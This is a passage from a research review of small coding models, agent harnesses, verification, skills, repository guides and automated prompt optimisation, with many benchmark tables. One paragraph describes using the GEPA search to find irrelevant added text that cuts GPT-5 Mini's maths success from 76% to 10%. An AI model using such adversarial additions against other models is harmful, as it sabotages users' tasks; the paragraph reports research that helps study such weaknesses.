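Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, compared the two kinds of judge on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts per task. The judge's choice mattered on 36 of the 89 tasks, where some attempts had passed and others had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose a successful attempt on 24 of the 36 when it only read the transcripts, and got credit for 30 when it could also run checks. To run the checks, it first listed the task's requirements without seeing the attempt, so that the agent's account of its work could not influence the list. It then checked each requirement in a copy of the finished environment.

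The true improvement may be smaller than six tasks. When several attempts tied for first place, the judge got full credit if any of them succeeded, whereas a user would have to pick one. Running checks also took tens of minutes per attempt, while each comparison of transcripts took seconds. Sun and colleagues warn that weaker models may choose poor checks, so a 9-billion-parameter judge might gain less.

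A small model can usefully check its own work on short programs. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) compressed the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to 4 bits each to save memory. They had the model write both programs and tests, then used the test results to choose a program. With eight attempts per problem, it came within 4 points of a single attempt by the uncompressed 32-billion-parameter version on all four benchmarks. With 50 attempts, it was slightly ahead on two and behind on the other two.

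Galanti and colleagues then investigated the remaining failures, using up to 500 attempts per problem. On LiveCodeBench, the main obstacle was finding a solution, since 57% of the problems had no correct program among the 500. On BigCodeBench, the main obstacle was recognising a correct one, because correct and incorrect programs often gave identical results on the model's tests. Using some of the benchmark's own tests for selection instead raised the score with 50 attempts from 53.5% to 67.9%.

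Terminal agents normally check their work before they finish, so their transcripts also show how well a small model uses its own checks. Luo and colleagues studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each attempt, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated the environment from that point and ran the official tests on it. This let them compare the results of the agent's own checks with those of the official tests. The table gives percentages for four of the agents.

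| | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution correct | 12.0 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Wrong solutions the agent detected | 69.8 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 57.8 |
| Detected errors it repaired | 23.7 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Solutions correct when its checks found no error | 29.8 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| Final solution correct | 26.6 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 77.5 |

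Qwen3.5-9B detected a larger share of its wrong solutions than any of the three stronger models did of theirs. Its mistakes may have been easier to find, so this does not show that it is a better judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that how well a judge detects errors depends on the ability of the model that made them, and that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes.

The small model struggled most with repairing errors. It fixed about a quarter of the errors it detected, while the other three fixed more than 70%. Across all ten agents, the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the final score. Selecting among finished attempts avoids this weakness because the judge doesn't have to fix anything.

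Passing the small model's own checks is also weak evidence that a solution is correct. Out of 100 first solutions by Qwen3.5-9B, about 12 are correct, and 11 of those pass its checks. About 27 of the 88 wrong ones also pass. So fewer than a third of the solutions that pass are correct, even though the checks catch most of the wrong ones. As with weak tests, this happens because so many of the first solutions are wrong.

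Luo and colleagues tried to teach small models to check and repair their work better. Qwen3.5-9B wrote a first solution, and then GLM-5.2 checked it and fixed any errors. They kept about 7,400 successful examples and trained Qwen3.5-9B only on the part GLM-5.2 wrote. Its score rose from 26.6% to 36.3%. Training on complete attempts by GLM-5.2 at the same tasks raised it only to 27.7%, perhaps because those examples showed the small model how to repair GLM-5.2's mistakes instead of its own.

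## Tools and the software around the model

Changing the harness can move an agent's score by tens of points without changing the model's weights. On terminal tasks, Suvarna and colleagues measured 43.1% for Qwen3.5-9B with one harness and 25.0% with another. A weak model with a good harness can therefore beat a stronger model with a poor one, but the stronger model usually scores higher when both use the good harness.

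### One run, step by step

Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar program that treats 1900 as a leap year. In the harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, a run would go roughly like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, the bug report and a list of tools, with the arguments that each tool takes.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a request to search the project for `is_leap`.
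3. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the prompt for the next step.
4. The model asks to edit the file that contains the function. If it has not read the file yet, the harness refuses and returns an error message.
5. After the edit, the harness checks the file for syntax errors and undefined names, and adds anything it finds to the result.
6. The model runs the project's tests, then either makes another change or declares the work finished.

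The prompt grows at every step, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the history gets too long, this harness replaces old tool results with short placeholders. If that does not free enough space, it has the model summarise the oldest steps. It also adds a reminder to the prompt when the model makes too many identical calls in a row.

Every harness needs a stop rule, which usually ends the run when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps or time. In *SWE-Serve*, a benchmark of changes to software that runs language models, Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) let each agent work until it finished or reached 350 steps or 210 minutes. Only 2.4% of attempts failed because they hit one of these limits. The tested models were mostly large and recent, and a stop rule that relies on the model's signal works much less well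 for very small ones.

Harnesses also differ in the tools they provide. mini-SWE-agent has only one, the bash command line, so the model has to search and edit files by writing shell commands. OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing. Fan and colleagues found that ready-made tools helped models that were weak at bash. Models that were good at bash managed without them, and often cost much less to run because they could combine several operations in one command.

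### A minimal harness against a full one

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and five from DeepSeek. They used three benchmarks:

- 300 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro,
- 70 tasks from ProgramBench, where the agent can run a finished program and has to write a new version of it from scratch, and
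- the 54 tasks of GitTaskBench, where the agent uses an existing code project to do some practical job.

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode, the full harness, raised the score of the weakest Qwen model, Qwen3-Max, by about 6 points and that of the strongest, Qwen3.7-Max, by 2.67 points. In a sample of 300 tasks, those gains amount to about 18 tasks and 8 tasks, so chance could explain some of the difference.

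The five DeepSeek models did not follow the same smooth trend. OpenCode barely helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and helped the middle models more. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored nearly the same with OpenCode (34.3%) as with mini-SWE-agent (33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complicated harness reliably, or strong enough to solve most of the same tasks without one.

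Qwen3-Max read nearly three times as many tokens per task with the OpenCode harness as with mini-SWE-agent, and Qwen3.7-Max read about twice as many, so extra computation may explain part of OpenCode's advantage. Extra computation cannot explain all the differences in cost, though, because Qwen3.5-Plus read fewer tokens with OpenCode.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where only the newest model in each family, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. Results on GitTaskBench were similar, although somewhat weaker models also improved.

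Hu and colleagues' explanation is that repairing a fault follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions, while rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines. Only a strong model can use the extra tools to organise that work. They also note that developers may have trained recent models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, in which case a harness would help less on those tasks.

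The study ranks its models by their scores on a coding index, not by parameter count, so it is only indirect evidence about size.

### An older model with better software

Hu and colleagues also collected results from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. Two Claude models and two harnesses make a small but complete comparison, in per cent of tasks solved:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
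|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9 | 70.4 |

The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher with OpenHands, a full harness, than Claude 4 Sonnet does with a minimal one. When both models use OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet leads by 4 points.

OpenHands eliminated about 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 16% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, so it helped the weaker model more, even allowing for that model's greater room to improve. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's win depends on OpenHands. With two other harnesses on the leaderboard, it scored 62.4% and 63.2%, both below Claude 4 Sonnet with mini-SWE-agent.

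Both models are now old. The comparison shows that a harness can make up for a weaker model, but Anthropic has not published either model's size, so the weaker one may not be smaller. Leaderboard entries can also differ in settings other than the model and harness.

### Parts that help and parts that hurt

Hu and colleagues added the parts of a full harness to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

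Some of the parts were subagents, which are separate runs of the model that each start with a fresh history, do one job and report back to the main agent. The task-specific subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new version's, and reviewed the work before submission. The general subagents had broad roles such as requirements analysis, design and testing.

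The table shows the change in score, in points, compared with mini-SWE-agent alone.

| Added part | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning and written skills gave smaller gains, and general subagents lowered both models' scores. The version with all the parts came within about 2 points of OpenCode and Anthropic's commercial harness, Claude Code, even though it included the parts that lowered scores on their own.

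The gains seem to come from better-directed work. On one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rebuild jq, a tool for processing data files. With mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved, but its own version passed only 25% of the tests. With all the added parts, it ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. On another task, it ran the original only three times with mini-SWE-agent and passed 62%. With all the added parts, it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%.

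Context compression more than halved the number of tokens the models read, but Hu and colleagues think it also removed requirements and debugging details that the models needed later. These models could work with a lot of text before losing any of it, since compression began only at 350,000 tokens.

Compression can help a lot when the context window is small. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which managing the history better under a tight limit raised the number of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Fan and colleagues found that context management helped most with small windows, mainly by preventing runs from ending when the window overflowed. People running a small model at home often have a small window because the history takes up memory, so compression may be one of the more useful parts of the software for them.

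The value of planning seems to depend on the model. Fan and colleagues tested a Mistral model and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters). An explicit plan kept the weaker models working long enough to attempt an edit, which raised both their success rate and their cost. For the stronger models, the plan mostly eliminated unnecessary checks after an edit, which lowered cost but hardly changed accuracy.

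In some harnesses, even strong models may lose accuracy without a plan. In *HarnessPro* (2026), whose experiments include GPT-5.5, removing the planner from one version of the harness lowered its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 79.0% to 73.0% and raised the cost per task. Removing the part that writes tests lowered scores by 3.4 to 10 points across two benchmarks.

### Six harnesses and three lightweight models

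*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested every combination of six harnesses and three models that fit on a single data-centre chip. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters and GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion, but both are mixture-of-experts models with about 3 billion active. Devstral-Small is a dense model with 24 billion parameters.

Four of the harnesses let the model choose each step. AutoCodeRover has separate phases for searching the code and writing a change, and Agentless uses a fixed sequence of steps. The table shows how many of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks each combination solved in one attempt.

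| | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 |

The best and worst harnesses for Qwen3-Coder-Next differed by 44 tasks. Part of this difference comes from AutoCodeRover and Agentless, which Zhao and colleagues ran without some of their usual testing steps. Among the other four harnesses, the best and worst still differed by 41 tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 32 for Devstral-Small, but only 9 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

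No harness was best for every model. SWE-agent tied for best harness when running GLM-4.7-Flash but did very badly with Qwen3-Coder-Next, where 95% of failed runs got stuck without making progress or ran out of budget. When Qwen3-Coder-Next used OpenHands, 32% of failed runs ended in those ways. Devstral-Small did best with OpenHands, whose maintainers helped develop the model.

A comparison that uses only one harness can therefore rank two models in the wrong order if the harness suits only one of them. With SWE-agent, GLM-4.7-Flash solved more than twice as many tasks as Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has more than twice as many total parameters. Qwen3-Coder-Next was ahead with each of the other three harnesses that let the model choose its steps.

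None of the lightweight models matched the large commercial ones. The best lightweight combination solved 63 of the 100 tasks. According to leaderboard records for the same tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 68 and GPT-5 solved 70, both with OpenHands. The lightweight combination used 15.6 million tokens per solved task, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 2.8 million for Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.0 million for GPT-5. A small model needs less computation per token, but how much less is unknown because the makers of Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 have not published the models' sizes.

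Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 79 of the tasks with at least one of the six harnesses, more than either commercial model solved with a single harness. But that total gives Qwen3-Coder-Next six attempts at each task, and six attempts with one good harness might have solved as many. Zhao and colleagues had no repeated runs to test this.

### Very small models that finish with nothing written

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, studied four models small enough for a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Three were Qwen3.5 models with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, and the fourth was IBM's Granite 4.2, with 3.7 billion. Each model worked on 18 tasks with five harnesses. The tasks mixed programming with data analysis and report writing, and each required specific output files.

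A program scored the files from 0 to 1, and a run that exceeded its time limit scored 0. The average scores were:

| | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | goose | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75B | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.112 | 0.186 | 0.012 |
| 1.9B | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.372 | 0.029 |
| 3.7B | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| 4.7B | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.150 |

The 0.75B model with the Mingbird harness scored slightly higher than a model more than six times its size, the 4.7B model with the OpenCode harness. That lead is unreliable, because the small model averaged only 0.503, and 0.431 when Wang and Huang ran it again. When both models used the same harness, the 4.7B model always scored higher.

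A mixture-of-experts model with 35.5 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, averaged about 0.95 with both Mingbird and goose. The 4.7B model fell well behind with goose but did as well with Mingbird, where scores were so close to the maximum that the larger model had little room to show an advantage.

Many of the low scores came from runs that left none of the required files. This happened in 127 of the 357 usable runs, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, as if the work were complete. Missing all the required files was least common with Mingbird (4 of 70 runs) and most common with mini-SWE-agent (50 of 72). The smallest Qwen models often failed to write commands in the format mini-SWE-agent requires, so the harness ended the run.

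A common cause of empty runs with the 0.75B model was a failing command that it repeated until its context window was full. The tests ran on a Windows computer, in a folder whose name contained a space. In one run with pi, the model tried to list the folder's contents without quotation marks around the name, and the command failed. The model made 274 such calls before the window filled up. With Mingbird, the model also began to repeat itself on this task, but the harness blocked the repeated call and shortened the history. The model then wrote its files and scored 0.786.

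When Wang and Huang removed Mingbird's rule against repeated calls and changed nothing else, the 0.75B model's average score fell by 0.411. On eight of the 18 tasks, the model wrote a required file only when the rule was active, and no task showed the reverse. The size of the effect is uncertain because each version ran only once per task, and simply rerunning a task with this model changed the score by 0.37 on average.

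They had expected a different part of Mingbird to matter most, the six checks it runs before stopping, such as whether the promised files exist. The other four harnesses stop when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or steps. Turning off all six checks lowered the average by 0.080 at 0.75B and 0.117 at 1.9B, differences that chance could explain, and had almost no effect on the two larger models. At 1.9B, though, three runs left no files when the checks were off, while every run left files when they were on.

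Wang and Huang wrote Mingbird, the tasks and the scoring program, so the tasks may suit their harness. Mingbird also tells the model that it is running on Windows, and the other harnesses do not. The scoring is also shallow, since two human reviewers independently judged the content wrong in eight of 34 outputs that received full marks. These results are good evidence that a harness can keep a very small model from getting stuck, but weaker evidence that the finished work is correct.

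### Whether weak or strong models gain more

Researchers have found that better harnesses sometimes help weak models most, which narrows the gap between small and large models, and sometimes help strong models most, which widens it.

Weaker models gained more in Hu and colleagues' results on issue repair, and in some experiments outside code writing. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models long collections of documents or Python programs and asked questions that required searching them. With its best harness, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 60% to 68%.

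In the same study, changing the harness did not help every model. Kimi-K2.6, another weak model on these tasks, never scored above 1.5% with any harness. Qwen3.8-27B got its best score with OpenCode and was almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because OpenCode lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 60% to 40.5%.

In a document-reading experiment in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model with a harness beat a 72-billion-parameter model without one. On another test in the study, a harness raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.359 to 0.641 but added at most 0.005 to the score of a model ten times larger.

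The ProgramBench results favour strong models, as do some of the results in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models with three harnesses on general tasks such as web research. On the harder tasks, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, and by 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before collecting the data, Starace had predicted the opposite, that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

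Those figures leave out runs that a software fault cut short. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the difference for Opus was only 14 points, less than the 20 points for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5, another strong model, varied by 6 points. The experiment is good evidence that strong models don't always gain less, but it does not establish that they always gain more.

A harness can also demand too much of a small model or give it too little help. In *It's Not the Size*, Cho (2026) tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on 24 tasks. A harness that planned, carried out, checked and repaired the work succeeded on 95% of the tasks it ran with Google's Gemma 4 E2B. But a minimal harness, which only put marker tags around the prompt, did worse than no harness for two of the three models.

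Wang and Huang tried to measure the trend directly but concluded that their data could not settle it. The gap between the best and worst of their five harnesses was somewhat larger for the 4.7B model than for the 0.75B model, because the best harness improved while mini-SWE-agent failed at nearly every size. But Mingbird's lead over the next-best harness fell from 0.461 to 0.071, because that harness improved and both came close to the maximum score.

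Much of the disagreement may come from treating all harnesses as the same kind of help. Blocking repeated commands or supplying an editing tool helps with things a model cannot reliably do for itself, so a weak model has more to gain. Subagents and large sets of tools give a model more ways to work, but the model has to be good enough to use them. This would explain why the middle DeepSeek models gained most on issue repair and only the newest models gained on ProgramBench.

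For current large models on familiar tasks, the harness may hardly affect accuracy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and ran three open models with three harnesses on the remaining 642. Differences between harnesses explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for differences between models. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another.

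These models solved 84% to 98% of the tasks, so a better harness could add little. The harness mattered most for Inkling, the weakest of them, which scored 84.1% with pi and 91.6% with OpenCode. The other two models' scores varied by less than 2 points. Even with its best harness, Inkling scored lower than GLM-5.3 did with its worst (95.6%).

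## Written instructions, skills and plans

Written guidance takes little effort to provide because programmers can reuse it in every later run. Good guidance can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one that lacks it. But much of the guidance that programmers now give to agents has no measurable effect on success, and the stronger model usually stays ahead when both get the same guidance.

### One task in two wordings

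Suppose someone asks a model to "write a function that splits a restaurant bill evenly". The obvious program divides the total by the number of people. If three people share a bill of $10.00, each share is $3.333..., and rounding to $3.33 leaves the restaurant a cent short.

A more precise request would be:

> Write `split_bill(total_cents, people)`. Return a list of whole numbers of cents that add up to exactly `total_cents`. If the bill does not divide evenly, people at the start of the list pay one cent more. Raise a `ValueError` if `people` is less than 1.

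Now `split_bill(1000, 3)` has only one right answer, `[334, 333, 333]`. Some of the added text records the user's decisions, such as the function's name and who pays the extra cent, which no model of any size could work out from the vague version. The rule that the shares must add up to the total instead warns of a common mistake. A strong model might avoid it anyway, so the warning helps a weak model more.

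The precise wording still leaves the model to choose a method. A plan would also give the steps: divide the total, round each share down to the cent, then hand out the leftover cents one at a time.

Writing a precise description can require knowing the solution. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from real software projects and found many of the original issue reports too vague to test. They had a language model rewrite each report in six parts, including the steps to reproduce the fault, the expected behaviour and a specification. They showed the model the original fix but told it not to reveal the solution, and found no leaks when they checked.

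### Skills written by people

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The agent sees a one-line description and opens the rest if the skill looks relevant.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without. The skills had to provide expertise on a whole class of problems, and the team rejected any that contained commands or numbers taken from a task's solution.

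Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the 16 software engineering tasks, the rate rose from 37.6% to 49.2%. That gain of 11.6 percentage points was the second smallest of the eight fields, while natural science gained 29 points. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that skills help less in subjects that the models' training already covered well.

These gains are close to a best case, because the team used only skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

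The table compares a weaker and a stronger model from each of five developers, all using the OpenHands harness. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved across all eight fields combined, so they are only indirect evidence about programming.

| Weaker and stronger model | Weaker, no skills | Weaker, with skills | Stronger, no skills | Stronger, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 | 29.9 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
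| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 33.5 | 47.2 | 42.1 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | 27.5 | 44.7 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 20.1 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 and M3 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 53.0 |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that smaller models with skills can match larger models without them. In three of these five pairs, the weaker model with skills beat the stronger one without them. The Claude and MiniMax leads were only about five points each, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash won by 18 points, but it had no deficit to overcome, because it was already level with V4 Pro when neither had skills.

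When both models had skills, the stronger one did better in all five pairs, and in four of them its lead was larger than without skills. The agents usually opened the skills, so the weaker models probably had trouble carrying out the instructions.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, tested GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 on 40 tasks from SkillsBench. Skills raised the smaller model's success rate from 26.7% to 42.5%. GPT-5.5 reached 64.2% with the same skills, but cost 6.5 times as much per task. The smaller model could make six attempts for the price of one GPT-5.5 run, but someone would then have to choose among them.

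### Skills written by models

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could write their own skills. A model first read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with only those skills. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did with no skills. Skills written by people had raised the same models' scores by 18 to 25 points.

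Some of this failure had little to do with how well the skills were written, because in 10 of the 12 runs that the team examined with two of the harnesses, the agent never opened them. Other skills contained mistakes. For example, a script for measuring vital signs by radar had checks that were too loose to catch its implausible results. The experiment included no small models, which would probably write worse skills.

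Automatic revision can make model-written skills much better. *Skill∞* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks. The model solved 45.5% of them without skills, 42.9% with skills it wrote for itself, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with skills refined by the Skill∞ system. The refined skills also did best on the 14 software tasks, where human-written skills raised the score from 40.0% to 47.1%. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the original study.

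### Public skills on software tasks

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested skills that programmers can download from public collections. They paired each of 98 skills with a real software project and had a language model write ten tasks that called for that skill. They ran agents on GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2.6, using two harnesses for Kimi-K2.6.

The agents passed an average of 76.9% of the tests with skills and 76.6% without. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and the other 92 had no significant effect. Testing 98 skills at the usual 5% threshold should produce about five significant results by chance, so some of those six effects may not be real.

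The most convincing success is a skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's settings. The skill raised the share of tests passed by 18 percentage points on average, and by at least 10 in all four setups. The model used the library in every run with the skill, but in half of the runs without it, the model wrote its own code for reading settings, which often failed the tests.

A skill for the testing tool Vitest made up for a weakness in one of four set-ups. The projects came without their testing software installed. With the skill, GPT-5.4 Mini installed the software on all ten tasks instead of only four, and its share of tests passed rose by 41 percentage points. The other three set-ups nearly always installed the software even without the skill, and it gave them no consistent benefit.

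SWE-Skills-Bench and SkillsBench probably reached different results because they chose different tasks and skills. SkillsBench kept tasks on which its skills made a difference. The tasks in SWE-Skills-Bench spelled out their acceptance criteria in detail, which may have left the skills little to add. Both studies also gave the agent suitable skills, whereas *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that an agent in ordinary use has to choose from whatever skills are installed.

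### Repository guides

A repository guide, usually a file named AGENTS.md, describes how a project is organised and how to build and test it. More than 60,000 public projects have one. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these guides help Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Mini and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder.

The agents attempted SWE-bench Lite and 138 new problems from 12 less familiar projects, whose developers had written their own guides. For both sets of problems, each agent's model also wrote guides, following the procedure its maker recommended.

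Model-written guides lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new problems. Developer-written guides raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although developer-written guides did significantly better than model-written ones. Model-written guides raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new problems, and developer-written ones raised it by up to 19%.

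The agents followed the guides. When a guide mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But project overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer to reach them, partly because it searched for the guide and reread it, even though the text was already in its prompt.

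Having a stronger model write the guides did not consistently help either. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 wrote them for GPT-5.1 Mini and Qwen3-Coder, the smaller models scored about 2 points higher on SWE-bench Lite than with their own guides, but about 3 points lower on the new problems.

All the projects were in Python, which models know well, so guides may help more with rarer languages. Findings also differ on whether guides make agents more efficient. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which they did so for Codex agents, but that study did not control for how the model received the guide.

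### When more instruction hurts

Instructions can conflict with the task. In one test by Han, Zhang and colleagues, the agent had to write four automation files in a folder called `ci/`. Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for almost exactly this kind of file, but the template's first line named a different folder. Haiku used that folder, so the tests could not find the files and 14 of the 16 checks failed. Across the study, missing or misplaced files accounted for a third of the cases in which a skill lowered the score by 50 points or more.

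A skill can also lead an agent away from a simple method that would have worked. Li, Liu and colleagues found that skills lowered the average score on 13 of their 87 tasks. Some of these skills prescribed an elaborate procedure when a short program would have been enough, and others required a tool that the agent could not debug.

Long instructions may help less than short ones. In SkillsBench, scores rose 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, but only 10 points on tasks with four or more. Scores rose less than one point on tasks with the longest skills, but there were only five such tasks, and they may have differed in other ways.

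Shortening a skill by summarizing it may remove details that a small model needs. In Xu and Wu's experiment, GPT-5.4 Mini's success rate fell from 42.5% to between 29.2% and 37.5% when a language model condensed the skills, but was 44.2% when a program deleted some sentences and kept the rest word for word. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

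### Improving a prompt by trial and error

People usually improve a prompt by trying it, reading the failures and changing the wording. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this process. GEPA changes only the text and leaves the model's weights alone. It works as follows:

1. Divide the practice tasks into a set for finding mistakes and a set for comparing prompts. Score a simple starting prompt on the comparison set.
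2. Choose a prompt to revise from those found so far. A prompt is eligible if it has the best score on at least one comparison task and no other prompt matches or beats it everywhere. Prompts that lead on more tasks have a better chance of selection.
3. Run the model with this prompt on a few tasks from the other set, and keep the transcripts, scores and any error messages.
4. Give all of this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
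5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it scores higher than the old one, score it on the comparison set and keep it.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average score on the comparison set.

For the bill-splitting task, a failed test might lead to a new line in the prompt, such as "when dividing money, check that the parts add up to the total". The same line could also help with a task about invoices.

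Keeping several prompts matters because one with a mediocre average score may contain a useful rule that the best prompt lacks. With Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, GEPA, which keeps several prompts, raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 6 points for always revising the current best prompt.

The main experiments covered mathematics, question answering and other tasks outside programming. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score from 45.2% to 54.9%, slightly above the 53.0% that GPT-4.1 Mini scored with its starting prompts. With GEPA, GPT-4.1 Mini rose to 65.2%. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1 Mini's size.

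The same search can find harmful text. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to look for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without changing the task. Adding a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, lowered its success rate from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

GEPA's *Automatically Learning Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called gskill. Another program generates about 300 practice tasks from a software project, and GEPA uses them to write a skill for that project. The developers first tested this with GPT-5 Mini and the mini-SWE-agent harness. On Bleve, a search library written in Go, the skill raised the success rate on unseen tasks from 24% to 93%.

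They then gave the same skill to two Claude models in the Claude Code harness. *optimize_anything* (2026), the paper behind the system, reports these success rates on Bleve, in per cent:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.3 | 98.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8 | 100 |

Haiku with the skill beat Sonnet without it and took half as long per task. However, the test set had only about 60 tasks, and Haiku led by just two. With the skill, Sonnet solved every task. On the other project, Jinja, Sonnet solved every task without a skill, so Haiku could not have beaten it.

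Haiku also had indirect help from a larger, more powerful model, which gskill uses to study the failures and write the skill. The practice and test tasks came from the same project, and the GEPA team describes them as fairly simple. Some of the skill's advice, such as running the tests early and making small changes, would suit any project, so the large gain for GPT-5 Mini may owe as much to better working habits as to knowledge of Bleve.

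Repository guides written by strong models gave no such benefit. A likely reason is that the models only read the project, while gskill kept changes that led to more solved tasks. Xu and Wu cite another system, SKILLER, which also uses the results of many runs to improve skills. Its developers report that a small model with an optimised skill beat a larger one with human-written skills.

### Plans from a larger model

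A larger model can also write instructions for one problem at a time. Olausson and colleagues found that weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model explained the errors. In the 2026 paper *PaT*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues from the Korean university POSTECH and Microsoft Research Asia used the larger model to divide up problems that the smaller one had failed to solve.

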